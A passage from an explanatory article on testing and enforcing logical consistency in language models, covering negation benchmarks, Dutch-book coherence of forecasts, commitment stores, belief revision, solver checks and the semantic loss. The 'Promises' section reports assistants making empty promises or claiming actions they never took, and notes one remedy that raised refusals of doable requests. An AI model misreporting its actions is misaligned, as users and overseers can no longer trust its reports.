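| De Morgan's laws ("not both" means "one or the other is false") | 100% | 100% |
| Inferences with several steps | 100% | 100% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the failures on nested negation, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The earlier 50% seems to reflect trouble with awkward English rather than conflicting beliefs about cats. People also find such questions difficult. Gu and Chen think the questions are even harder for models, but they didn't test any people.

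The collapse on quantifiers has a different cause. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions and was wrong every time. Without reasoning, it did so only five times. Some of the new mistakes were inconsistencies. The model gave that answer to 24 of the 50 basic questions and to 38 of their double negations, so in at least 14 families it gave different verdicts on equivalent questions. But if it had given that answer to all five versions of a question, a test that only compared its answers would have found nothing wrong.

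Telling the models to think step by step barely helped. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 61.7% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. Other models did well without it, and o4-mini, an older OpenAI model designed for reasoning, passed 96.9% of the families. Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026 with questions built from templates, so the percentages may not carry over to later models or to questions people normally ask.

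Questions that don't list possible answers can also expose contradictions. "Mercury" can't be the right answer to both "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "Which planet is not closest to the Sun?" *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on open and commercial models, which changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. When they did, they usually gave a sensible alternative of the same type. The open models changed their answers least often when they had been most confident in the original. This suggests that the word "not" often fails to override a strong association between the subject and the answer.

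### Bets that lose whatever happens

Forecasts usually come as probabilities, and it is less obvious when two probabilities conflict. Treating them as prices can reveal a conflict. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.7 to the president winning re-election and 0.5 to the president not winning. The forecaster should then regard 0.70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the president wins, and 0.50 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the president doesn't. Buying both tickets costs 1.20, but exactly one of them will pay 1, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whatever happens.

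Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.5, an opponent could buy both tickets from the forecaster for 0.80 and collect 1. The forecaster is safe only if the probabilities add to exactly 1. Bruno de Finetti proved more generally that a finite set of forecasts allows no sure-loss bet exactly when some probability distribution agrees with all of them. The guaranteed loss is a way of measuring incoherence, so nobody has to place a bet.

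The forecast of 0.7 isn't refuted if the president loses the election, because unlikely things happen. But if a set of bets at the forecast odds is sure to lose money, the forecasts can't all be the right probabilities on any single body of evidence.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks of this kind to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a claim and its denial, with probabilities a and b, they measured the violation as

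−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This penalty is the profit an opponent can guarantee in a market where prices move in response to bets. It is zero when a and b add up to 1, about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.04 for 0.7 and 0.5. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is nearly 0.06, although their sum is only 0.1 away from 1. The larger penalty makes sense because a probability of 0.01 for the denial implies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the claim, whereas a probability of 0.89 for the claim implies odds of only about 8 to 1.

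Paleka and colleagues counted a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58% of claims and denials built from prediction-market questions, and on 52% of those built from news articles. They asked every question separately, so the model never saw its other answers.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares questions asked in separate chats with questions asked in one chat. A model that is coherent only within a chat can still give different users conflicting forecasts. The paper also tests whether models revise probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. Models generally made mistakes without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer when the task supplied all the necessary probabilities. With the ability to run code, they could approximate the answer even in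 cases that have no exact formula. However, a forecast about an election doesn't come with the probabilities needed for such a calculation.

### Coherence and accuracy

Coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models to forecast next-day stock returns for 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of every event these ranges can form except the impossible and certain ones, which left 14. Then they calculated the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per unit staked.

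The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to both a claim and its denial would lose 0.2 on this measure. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) between 0.197 and 0.216. But the rankings by profit and by Brier score largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91.

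Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, though this depended on the check. Accuracy was most closely related to whether a model's probability for "P and Q" equalled its probability for P multiplied by its probability for Q given P. This check's correlation with Brier scores was 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the figures were 0.60 and −0.36. The researchers note that part of the overall relationship may exist because better models are both more accurate and more consistent.

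Making a model more consistent need not make it more accurate. One program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, then adjusted the probabilities so that nobody could guarantee a profit by betting against them. The resulting forecasts were more consistent on the relation the program had used, but they were not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both. The share of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation test but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the test with reworded questions. A forecaster could pass both tests by answering 50% to every question.

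Coherent forecasts can also be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar note that someone who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A test that only compares a model's answers with each other would also pass a model that consistently described whales as fish with gills.

Probabilities can also match the facts on average and still be incoherent. A forecaster is calibrated if claims given a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the home team wins 70% of football matches. In half of the matches, chosen at random, a forecaster gives 0.7 to a home win and 0.5 to its denial. In the other half, the forecaster gives 0.5 to a home win and 0.3 to its denial. Claims at 0.7 come true 70% of the time and claims at 0.3 come true 30% of the time. The claims at 0.5 are an even mixture of home wins and denials, so they come true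 half the time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but open to a sure loss on every match. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, found that widely used methods of estimating a model's confidence violate coherence conditions while appearing well calibrated. A coherence test can therefore detect faults that a calibration test misses, but it can't replace one.

### Consistency by declining to commit

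A system can avoid contradicting itself by never taking a position, which is called vacuous consistency. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) looked for it in four open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 204 problems from the FOLIO dataset. Each FOLIO problem gives premises in English and a conclusion that the premises prove, refute or leave open.

For each problem, a model was asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises and, separately, whether its denial follows, and the probability of "yes" was recorded each time. Consistent premises can't prove both, so the answers counted as a violation whenever the two probabilities added up to more than 1. A model counted as taking a side if the probability of one "yes" was at least 0.60 and at least 0.10 higher than the other.

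| Model | Problems with a violation | Problems where it took a side | Correct when it took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.4% | 7.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.1% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| Phi-2 | 78.9% | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 100% | 79.4% | 34.6% |

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the fewest violations, but it took a side on only about 15 problems, which is also too few for its 80% accuracy on them to mean much. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the smaller Qwen model's (38.2% against 40.2%), so its better consistency came from saying "yes" less often. TinyLlama took a side on most problems and violated the condition on every one.

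Answering "no" to both questions is correct when the premises leave the conclusion open. But Qwen2.5-3B answered "no" to both on more than 90% of the problems, whether the premises proved the conclusion, refuted it or left it open. A double "no" is a claim that the premises leave the conclusion open, not an abstention, and for most of these problems that claim is false. The negation test can't detect the mistake because the two answers don't contradict each other.

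Mohammad and Hasan describe a trade-off between consistency and commitment, which follows partly from their definitions. They define commitment as the sum of the two "yes" probabilities and a violation as the amount by which this sum exceeds 1, so a model with a commitment of 1 or less can't have a violation. A perfect reasoner would avoid the trade-off because its probabilities would add up to 1 when the premises settle the question and 0 when they don't. It would take a side whenever it should and never incur a violation.

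These were very small models, but GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, which suggests that larger models can also avoid definite answers too often. Testers can account for this by reporting how often a model gives a definite answer, and how often those answers are right, alongside its rate of contradictions.

### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Most of these tests compare two answers, so they can miss contradictions that involve three. As the truth table for p, "if p then q" and "not q" showed, three statements can be inconsistent even when any two of them are consistent. The same is true of probabilities. In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. Any two of these numbers are compatible, but the first two should add up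 to the third and instead add up to 0.7833. An opponent can therefore make a guaranteed profit by betting on all three events.

Some conflicts appear only when many statements are taken together. The historian's 300 claims and her preface form an inconsistent set of 301 statements, but if the claims are independent, any 300 of the statements are consistent. A tester who tried to check every combination for conflicts would soon have too many. Twenty statements form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million sets in all. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ sets.

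A solver can check a hundred statements for contradictions without testing each subset separately. Adding statements to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent, so one check of all hundred together will find a conflict if there is one. Solvers often solve large practical problems quickly, but every known method takes exponential time on some inputs.

Probabilities raise the same difficulty. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a computer can find the worst sure-loss bet in time that grows polynomially with the number of events and the number of distinct cases they can produce. But the number of cases doubles with each unrelated yes-or-no event, like the rows of a truth table. Andrews and Sarkar kept the calculation small by building many events out of a few cases. Their 14 events for one day involve only four cases, and four days involve 256.

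A model also has no fixed list of statements to check, because it will answer any question, and each new answer could conflict with earlier ones. Andrews and Sarkar point out that on their measure, incoherence can never decrease as a tester adds events. When they asked about two stocks together as well as each stock alone, measured incoherence rose significantly. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. A clean result therefore applies only to the questions asked and the wording used.

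### Which answer is wrong?

A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what. If a model refuses bail to a suspect and then grants it when the suspect's record is worse, either decision could be the mistake. An unsatisfiable core can reduce a long list of statements to a few that conflict, but deciding which of those is wrong takes other evidence. Trusting the model's most frequent answer may work for slips caused by awkward wording, but if the model has learned a common misconception, its most frequent answer will repeat it.

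*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* proposes choosing the consistent set of answers to which the model gives the most total weight. A solver can guarantee that the chosen answers don't contradict each other, but their truth still depends on whether the model gives more weight to true answers.

Sometimes an apparent contradiction comes from a mistake in the test. Fluri and colleagues treat two questions about banana exports as equivalent, although one asks about a fall "by 2035" and the other about a fall "before 2035". A forecaster who expected exports to fall during 2035 could reasonably give different answers. The researchers also assume that the record time for the men's 100 metres can't get slower, which is true unless officials annul a record. They checked their reworded questions by hand but acknowledge that some faulty ones may have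 got through. As models improve and real contradictions become rarer, such errors will make up a larger share of the apparent ones, so testers will have to check their own premises more carefully.

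## Can logic keep track of what a system has committed itself to?

A tester can ask a model a batch of questions and compare the answers. An assistant in daily use is harder to check, because nobody chooses the questions in advance, and it may tell a customer something in October that conflicts with what it told her in March. Someone has to keep a running record of the assistant's statements to catch such conflicts as they arise, and decide what should change when a new statement conflicts with earlier ones. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on both tasks long before language models existed.

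### Commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a record of speakers' commitments in his book *Fallacies* (1970). He wanted to explain what is wrong with begging the question, in which a speaker uses the disputed conclusion as a premise. Such an argument is valid in formal logic, as in "the moon is hollow, therefore the moon is hollow", so Hamblin looked for the fault in the conversation. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues", in which the participants take turns and follow rules.

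According to McMaster University notes on the book, some of these rules determine what a speaker may say next, given what has already been said. Others govern the commitment stores, which list what each speaker is committed to and change from turn to turn. If Ben asserts that the lift is safe, that statement enters his store. If Ana asks why, he has to give a reason or take the statement back. A reason that relies on the statement Ana is questioning breaks the rules, even though the argument is valid.

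A commitment store is public and doesn't show what Ben privately believes. A false statement can stay in it as long as nobody challenges it. Hamblin judged the premises of an argument by whether the other party accepts them, not by whether they are true. Commitment stores, like Brandom's scorekeeping, therefore work for a language model whether or not it has beliefs.

Later theorists worked out when a speaker may take a commitment back. In *Commitment in Dialogue*, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe hold speakers to some commitments but let them retract others. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a game for medical experts, either people or programs, in which retraction is normal. In its invented example, a psychologist diagnoses depression in a patient with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. An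 endocrinologist replies that the patient has no headache or back pain, which are common in depression, and that her dry skin and family history suggest an underactive thyroid. The psychologist concedes that this may be right and recommends thyroid tests. The game records the requests for reasons and the replies, so a doctor can later see why the diagnosis changed.

### Ada at the front desk

Suppose an assistant works at the front desk of an office where a contractor who enters needs a sponsor. During the morning it has said that Ada is a contractor, that she has no sponsor, that she may enter, and that she has a blue badge. Writing c for "Ada is a contractor", e for "Ada may enter", s for "Ada has a sponsor" and b for "Ada has a blue badge", we get:

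- the rule: if c and e, then s
- the assistant's commitments: c, not s, e, b

A solver reports that these cannot all be true. If we ask for an unsatisfiable core, it returns the rule, c, "not s" and e. The core omits the badge because it plays no part in the conflict. As with the three whale statements, an auditor who compared the assistant's statements in pairs would have found no contradiction.

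If the office won't change its rule, the assistant has to withdraw something.

| Statement withdrawn | Are the rest consistent? | What the rest now imply |
|---|---|---|
| Ada is a contractor | Yes | Ada is not a contractor |
| Ada has no sponsor | Yes | Ada has a sponsor |
| Ada may enter | Yes | Ada may not enter |
| Ada has a blue badge | No | Anything, in classical logic |

Withdrawing any one of three commitments would restore consistency, but logic alone can't determine which one to withdraw. Someone has to check Ada's contract or ask who invited her. The manager might reasonably suspend her permission in the meantime, because turning a legitimate contractor away for an hour does less harm than admitting the wrong person. That decision would be based on risk and wouldn't show that "Ada may enter" was the mistake.

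The last column matters when a system changes an answer to "I don't know". If the assistant withdraws "Ada is a contractor" and keeps everything else, its remaining statements imply that she is not a contractor. To leave the question open, it would also have to withdraw "Ada has no sponsor" or "Ada may enter".

### Beliefs stored with their reasons

If the assistant withdraws "Ada may enter", it should also reconsider whatever it inferred from that statement. In 1979 Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system that does this for a reasoning program. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) explains how it works. The program sends the system each new conclusion along with its justification, the statements that directly led to it. The system labels each statement "in" if the program currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't.

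Suppose the assistant inferred from "Ada may enter" that she will need a desk and a parking space. It has another reason to think she will need the parking space, because she is collecting equipment from the car park. When the system withdraws "Ada may enter", it follows the links to the conclusions drawn from it. It then withdraws the conclusion that she will need a desk, which has no other justification, but keeps the one about the parking space.

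A justification can also require that some statement be out. For example, "Ada may enter" might depend on "Ada has a pass" being in and "Ada's pass has expired" being out. If someone then reports that the pass has expired, "Ada may enter" goes out without producing a contradiction. This bookkeeping carries out the default reasoning that the owner of the car needed on Monday morning.

The links are equally useful for tracing a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it. Suppose a program has accepted a hundred statements and the next one conflicts with the third. If the program undid its most recent steps first, it would have to withdraw 98 statements to remove the conflict, and could then restore 97 of them. By tracing the justifications, it can go directly to the third statement.

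### Containing a contradiction

Finding out which statement about Ada is wrong may take days. Until then the assistant has to keep answering questions about everyone else, and a classical prover working from the assistant's whole record could derive that Ben may enter the vault.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 can prevent this. It labels every conclusion with all the assumptions behind it. Once the rule and the three statements about Ada turn out to conflict, the system records them as a contradictory set and can block any step that relies on all four, including the derivation about Ben. If people with blue badges may use the canteen, the system can still conclude that Ada may use it, because that conclusion depends only on her badge and the canteen rule.

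Conclusions that use only part of the contradictory set are harder to handle. "Ada may enter" still supports giving her a desk, but the other two statements and the rule imply that she may not enter. De Kleer's system separates these conclusions by having the program work within one chosen set of assumptions at a time. An operator could also flag every conclusion that depends on a disputed statement, so that nobody orders a desk for Ada before the dispute is settled.

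Another way to contain a contradiction is to change the logic. Shapiro's system, SNePS, uses a paraconsistent logic, in which the conflict over Ada implies nothing about Ben.

### Giving up as little as possible

None of this machinery picks the statement to withdraw. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a reasoner should change its beliefs, now known as AGM after their initials. It sets out conditions on three operations:

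- **Expansion** adds a statement.
- **Contraction** removes a statement.
- **Revision** adds a statement that conflicts with the existing ones and adjusts those to restore consistency. One can do this by contracting first, to remove whatever rules the new statement out, and then expanding.

Contraction can take more than deleting a sentence, because the theory treats a set of beliefs as including all its logical consequences. Suppose the assistant has also said that everyone with a blue badge may enter. Deleting "Ada may enter" then achieves nothing, because it still follows from that statement and the claim that Ada has a blue badge. The assistant would have to give up one of those two as well.

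Shapiro quotes two constraints from this literature. A change of belief should lose as little information as possible, and the beliefs given up should be the less important or less entrenched ones. If the assistant read in a signed contract that Ada is a contractor, but inferred from a blank box on a form that she has no sponsor, the claim about the sponsor is less entrenched and the assistant should give it up. This seems right, but the ranking comes from knowing how reliable contracts and forms are.

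Losing as little as possible is a worse guide to what to withdraw if loss is measured by counting statements. Suppose the assistant has drawn conclusions about a desk, a locker and a network account from "Ada may enter", and none from the other two statements. Withdrawing the permission would remove the most statements, so counting would lead the assistant to keep it, and a mistaken permission would become harder to remove as the assistant drew more conclusions from it.

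According to Shapiro, people who built truth maintenance systems and people who worked on AGM mostly ignored each other. In 1998 he knew of no working system that chose what to withdraw by counting how many statements would be lost. One system let its user rank the statements by importance, and another listed the candidates for withdrawal and let the user choose.

### A solver in the conversation

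Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, combined these ideas with language models. They wrote 390 case files on topics such as scheduling, access control and diagnosis. Each file gives premises and then bundles of about five related questions, with 2,450 bundles in all. For each question, the model must say whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it, or leave its truth unknown.

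Their method keeps a formal record B. It begins with the premises, and each answer adds a commitment ψ, so that after question t the record is Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ ∧ ψₜ. There are four steps:

1. **Extraction.** The model translates its own answer into logic. "Entailed" adds the statement to the record, "contradicted" adds its denial, and "unknown" adds nothing.
2. **Check.** A solver tests whether the record is still consistent. If it is, the answer stands.
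3. **Localization.** If the record is inconsistent, the solver returns a core of conflicting commitments.
4. **Repair.** The model sees the core and proposes a change, which the solver tests. It can change its current answer, weaken the extracted commitment or retract earlier ones. After two failed attempts, the answer becomes "unknown".

Their main measure is the share of bundles whose final record is consistent. They also measured how often the record was consistent along the way, how often a new answer introduced a contradiction, and how many commitments would have to change to remove the contradictions. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

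| Method | Correct answers | Consistent bundles | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Writing out reasoning first | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Across five models, the average share of consistent bundles rose from 52% to 91%. Voting produced the most correct answers but left more than a third of DeepSeek-R1's bundles inconsistent, because it settles each question separately. Showing the model the core also helped a little, since 88% of bundles ended up consistent when it had to retry without one.

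Salla and colleagues describe another baseline in which the model sees its previous answers, as in an ordinary chat. Their main results don't include it, so the comparison that matters most to someone running a chatbot is missing.

A consistent bundle can still contain mistakes. Only 6% of the bundles were inconsistent, but 15% of answers were wrong after repair. If the bundles are of equal size, at least 15% of them must contain a mistake, even if the mistakes are tightly clustered. If the mistakes were independent, more than half of the bundles would contain one.

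Consistency checking is particularly weak when a model answers "unknown", because that answer adds nothing to the record. Suppose a case file gives the rule about sponsors and states that Ada is a contractor with no sponsor. A model that answers "entailed" to "Ada may enter" produces a conflict, which disappears if the model switches to "unknown". The right answer is "contradicted", because the premises imply that she may not enter. The solver could have found this without the model by testing the premises together with "Ada may enter". The benchmark supplies formal premises for every case, so the solver could do more than check consistency. Consistency checking should be more useful where the premises leave many answers open and there are only the assistant's own statements to check against.

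Salla and colleagues deny that their gains are vacuous consistency, and report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17–19%, changing by less than one percentage point. That is reassuring about the full method, but hard to reconcile with the results for the version that only checks for conflicts and falls back on "unknown" when it finds one. In a second test, this version raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent bundles from 62% to 92%. If each newly consistent bundle needed at least one fallback, the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by about six percentage points, but it rose only from 18% to 19%.

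The labels have a similar problem. The paper states that solvers verified all of them, but the procedure it describes used a solver to check only 50 of the 390 case files. For the other 340, the researchers relied on agreement among three annotators. The solver confirmed the annotators' labels in all 50, which makes widespread errors unlikely, though the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% of case files.

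### Mistakes in the record

The solver checks the extracted commitments, which may not match the model's output. In a manual check, Salla and colleagues found that 91% to 95% of extracted commitments were accurate, depending on the type of case, though they describe a sample of 25 cases for each type and print results out of 40. At 93% accuracy, about three bundles in ten would contain at least one extraction error if the errors were independent. The researchers report that every failure they found led to a cautious "unknown". An extra variable may well cause a solver error, but a formula with a missing condition or misplaced "not" can still be well formed, so the solver won't necessarily reject it.

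The repair rule also affects what ends up in the record. It selects the repair that retracts the fewest earlier commitments, so it usually retracts the newest answer. AGM revision instead keeps the new statement, on the assumption that the reasoner has just learned it. But a model that answers another question about the same premises has received no new information, so there is no reason to favour either its latest answer or its earliest. Under the repair rule, the assistant will tend to retract Ada's permission to enter if it was asked about that last, and "no sponsor" if it was asked about her sponsor last, even though the order of the questions doesn't affect whether she has one.

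### Stories that have to hang together

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency over up to 100 turns. It turns the plots of 100 films into interactive stories, in which one model narrates and another plays a character who tries to break the plot. A ledger records the facts established so far, and a fixed list contains the plot rules, such as that an alliance must form before anyone betrays it. After each turn, a third model checks the narrator's text against both, and a confirmed conflict ends the story.

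GPT-5.2 did best of the six narrators, with 42% of its stories still free of detected conflicts after 20 turns. This corresponds to a risk of about 4% per turn that a conflict is detected. Newer models may do better, but even a 1% risk per turn would lead to conflicts in 18% of stories within 20 turns and 63% within 100.

GPT-4o-mini's stories contradicted an established fact almost as often when the player cooperated (56% of stories) as when the player was hostile (60%), although they lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22. A memory system that organizes earlier events into summaries reduced violations of the plot rules from 26% of stories to 4%. But it left factual conflicts almost unchanged, at 59%, and the narrator ignored the player's action in 38% of stories, up from 13%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries lost the details of what the player had done.

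Facts in a story are supposed to change. If a character on a bridge walks to a doorway, the ledger should mark her old location as no longer true but keep it so that someone can trace the history. If she appears in the doorway in the next scene without explanation, the auditor should report a conflict. Human experts reviewed 100 of the final results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed four. In all four, the auditor had reported a factual conflict, but the state of the story, or what a character knew, had arguably changed.

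### Changing one's mind

A useful record has to distinguish a change in the world, a correction and a real conflict. Treating every change as a contradiction would penalize people for learning. "Ada has no sponsor" at nine o'clock and "Ada has a sponsor" at two are consistent once we attach the times, and someone who discovers a mistake ought to correct it.

*TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for an investment assistant, built to handle the figures that investors constantly revise. The system tracks what the user has said rather than what the assistant has said, and it doesn't check logical consistency. It separates figures that a speaker decides on, such as a price target, from observations, such as a share price on a given day. A new price target replaces the old one, which remains in the history with the dates when it applied. A new share price is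 added alongside the old one, since both were true when stated.

The figure someone mentioned last is often not the one they are currently using. In one of Cheung and colleagues' test conversations, Sarah uses a discount rate of 8% to value a company and then raises it to 8.25%. Later she says she would add 0.25 percentage points if bond yields reached 4.3%. A system that looks for her latest remark might report 8.5%, but she is still using 8.25%. On questions about revised figures, TrackMem scored 86.5%, compared with 73.4% for the best competing memory system. When a different model read the retrieved notes, the gap was smaller, at 84.4% to 80.5%. The comparison favours TrackMem because Cheung and colleagues chose its configuration using the test questions but ran the other systems with their default settings.

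The system has been in use since July 2026, and several of its failures would also corrupt a logical record. It stored figures from the assistant's replies as though the user had stated them, which would put the assistant's commitments in the user's commitment store. Users wrote the same quantity as 0.08 and as 8%, so equal figures could look different. The system also copied rules about a user's whole portfolio onto each company under discussion, and when the user later changed a rule, only some of the copies changed.

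TrackMem must classify each new figure as either a revision of an old one or a measurement of something else. When this is unclear, it stores the two figures separately, because wrongly merging them would overwrite a correct value, while wrongly separating them only creates a duplicate. This is sensible for a memory system, but the duplicate could hide a contradiction from an auditor, because two incompatible figures for one quantity would appear as compatible figures for two different quantities.

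### Promises

Suppose Maria asks an assistant to remind her at nine tomorrow to return a library book, and it agrees. Its promise may be consistent with everything it has said, but if it runs only when she sends a message and has no scheduler, it can't keep the promise unless she happens to write at nine. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment in their paper *Empty Commitments*.

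Whether a promise is empty depends on what the assistant can do, so a checker needs premises about the assistant's tools, its memory, and whether it can act between messages. With these premises, the checker can detect an empty promise to send a reminder at nine tomorrow as soon as the assistant makes it. The assistant must also use the tools it has. If it has a scheduler but doesn't call it, it could keep the promise but has arranged nothing. "I've set a reminder" is a factual claim rather than a promise, and someone can check it against the log of the assistant's actions.

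An assistant that wrongly says the library is open can correct itself, but if it has promised Maria a reminder, deleting the promise from the record leaves her still expecting one. The record therefore has to show what the assistant promised, to whom, by when, and what would release it from the promise.

Tang and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests of this type. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of responses contained an empty promise or claimed an action that never happened. With a scheduler available, 14.8% of responses failed. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4% of cases without tools, mostly because it told users what it couldn't do. The same model also judged the responses, so that figure needs some caution.

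On a human-labelled sample, the checker caught 92% of failures, but only 69% of the responses it flagged were actual failures. It often flagged honest refusals and requests for more information as empty promises. Even after discounting all such disputed cases, the researchers estimated that the open-weight models without tools failed at least 31.5% of the time.

They tested three remedies. Telling the models what they could and couldn't do cut failures by about 21 percentage points when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to call the right tool or say no cut failures by about 41 points without tools, but with a scheduler it raised their refusal rate on requests they could have carried out by 9 points. Having the checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite worked best. It cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler,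 and caused few extra refusals. But a rewrite changes only the text of the reply, so if the assistant has a scheduler and failed to call it, Maria gets a more accurate answer but still no reminder.

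## Can logical rules be built into training and generation?

The checks described so far apply after a model has answered, but developers can also apply a rule earlier. During training, they can penalize the model for breaking the rule, which adjusts its parameters so that it breaks the rule less often. The penalty adds no computation once the model is in use, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. During generation, a program can prevent the model from writing anything the rule forbids, which guarantees compliance only in the parts of the text the program covers.

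### A penalty for breaking a rule

Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. Xu and colleagues introduced a loss for logical rules, the semantic loss, in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). To calculate it, one takes the model's probability for each statement in a rule, treats the statements as independent, and works out the probability that the rule holds. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

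loss = −ln P(the rule holds)

It is zero when the rule is certain to hold and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose the rule is "if A then B" and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.6. As in Richardson and colleagues' implication test, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

| The model | A | B | Probability that the rule holds | Loss |
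|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| becomes surer of B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| becomes unsure of A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| stops asserting A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The model that has stopped asserting A has the lowest loss in the table. If A is "a golden retriever is a dog", this is the wrong repair, because the model now satisfies the rule only vacuously. Like a wide-scope norm, the loss penalizes a combination of attitudes without determining which of them should change. In practice, which one training changes more depends on their current probabilities. When A is at 0.9 and B is at 0.6, raising B by 0.01 reduces the loss more than twice as much as lowering A by 0.01, so training would mostly raise B. When A is at 0.6 and B is at 0.05, training would mostly lower A. The evidence for A and B plays no part in either case.

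Treating the statements as independent also makes the penalty reward overconfidence. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Rex is a dog" and 0.6 to "Rex is a mammal", its probabilities are coherent, but the loss is still 0.22 because independence implies some chance that Rex is a dog and not a mammal. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proved that with independent probabilities the loss reaches zero only if the model is certain of enough statements to guarantee the rule. In this example, the model would have to be certain either that Rex is not a dog or that he is a mammal.

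Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that this bias comes from training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They trained a network on pairs of images representing a red and a green light, with the rule that at most one is on. They included pairs that broke the rule and did not observe the bias. This remedy works for images like these, but not for a rule such as "every dog is a mammal", because no examples break it.

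### Training on albatrosses and daffodils

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, applied the semantic loss to language models. They asked questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and used the probability of an affirmative answer as the probability of the statement. They tried three kinds of rule:

- **Negation:** exactly one of a statement and its denial is true.
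- **Factual implication:** if A then B, and A has the truth value recorded in a database.
- **Both:** the two rules above, applied together.

Fixing the truth value of A stops the model from lowering its loss by reducing the probability of A. If the database records A as true, the only acceptable outcome is for both A and B to be true. When the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.6, this outcome has a probability of 0.54 and the loss is 0.62. Reducing the probability of A to 0.1 would raise the loss to 2.8. However, someone has to know whether A is true, and once A is fixed as true, the rule is equivalent to labeling B as true.

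The training data covered seven subjects, including albatrosses, daffodils and computers, and the test covered 85 others. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The factual score (F1) is high only if the model accepts most true statements and few false ones. The implication column shows how often the model accepted B in rules where A is true. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

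| Trained on | Factual score | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Facts without rules | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Factual implication | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

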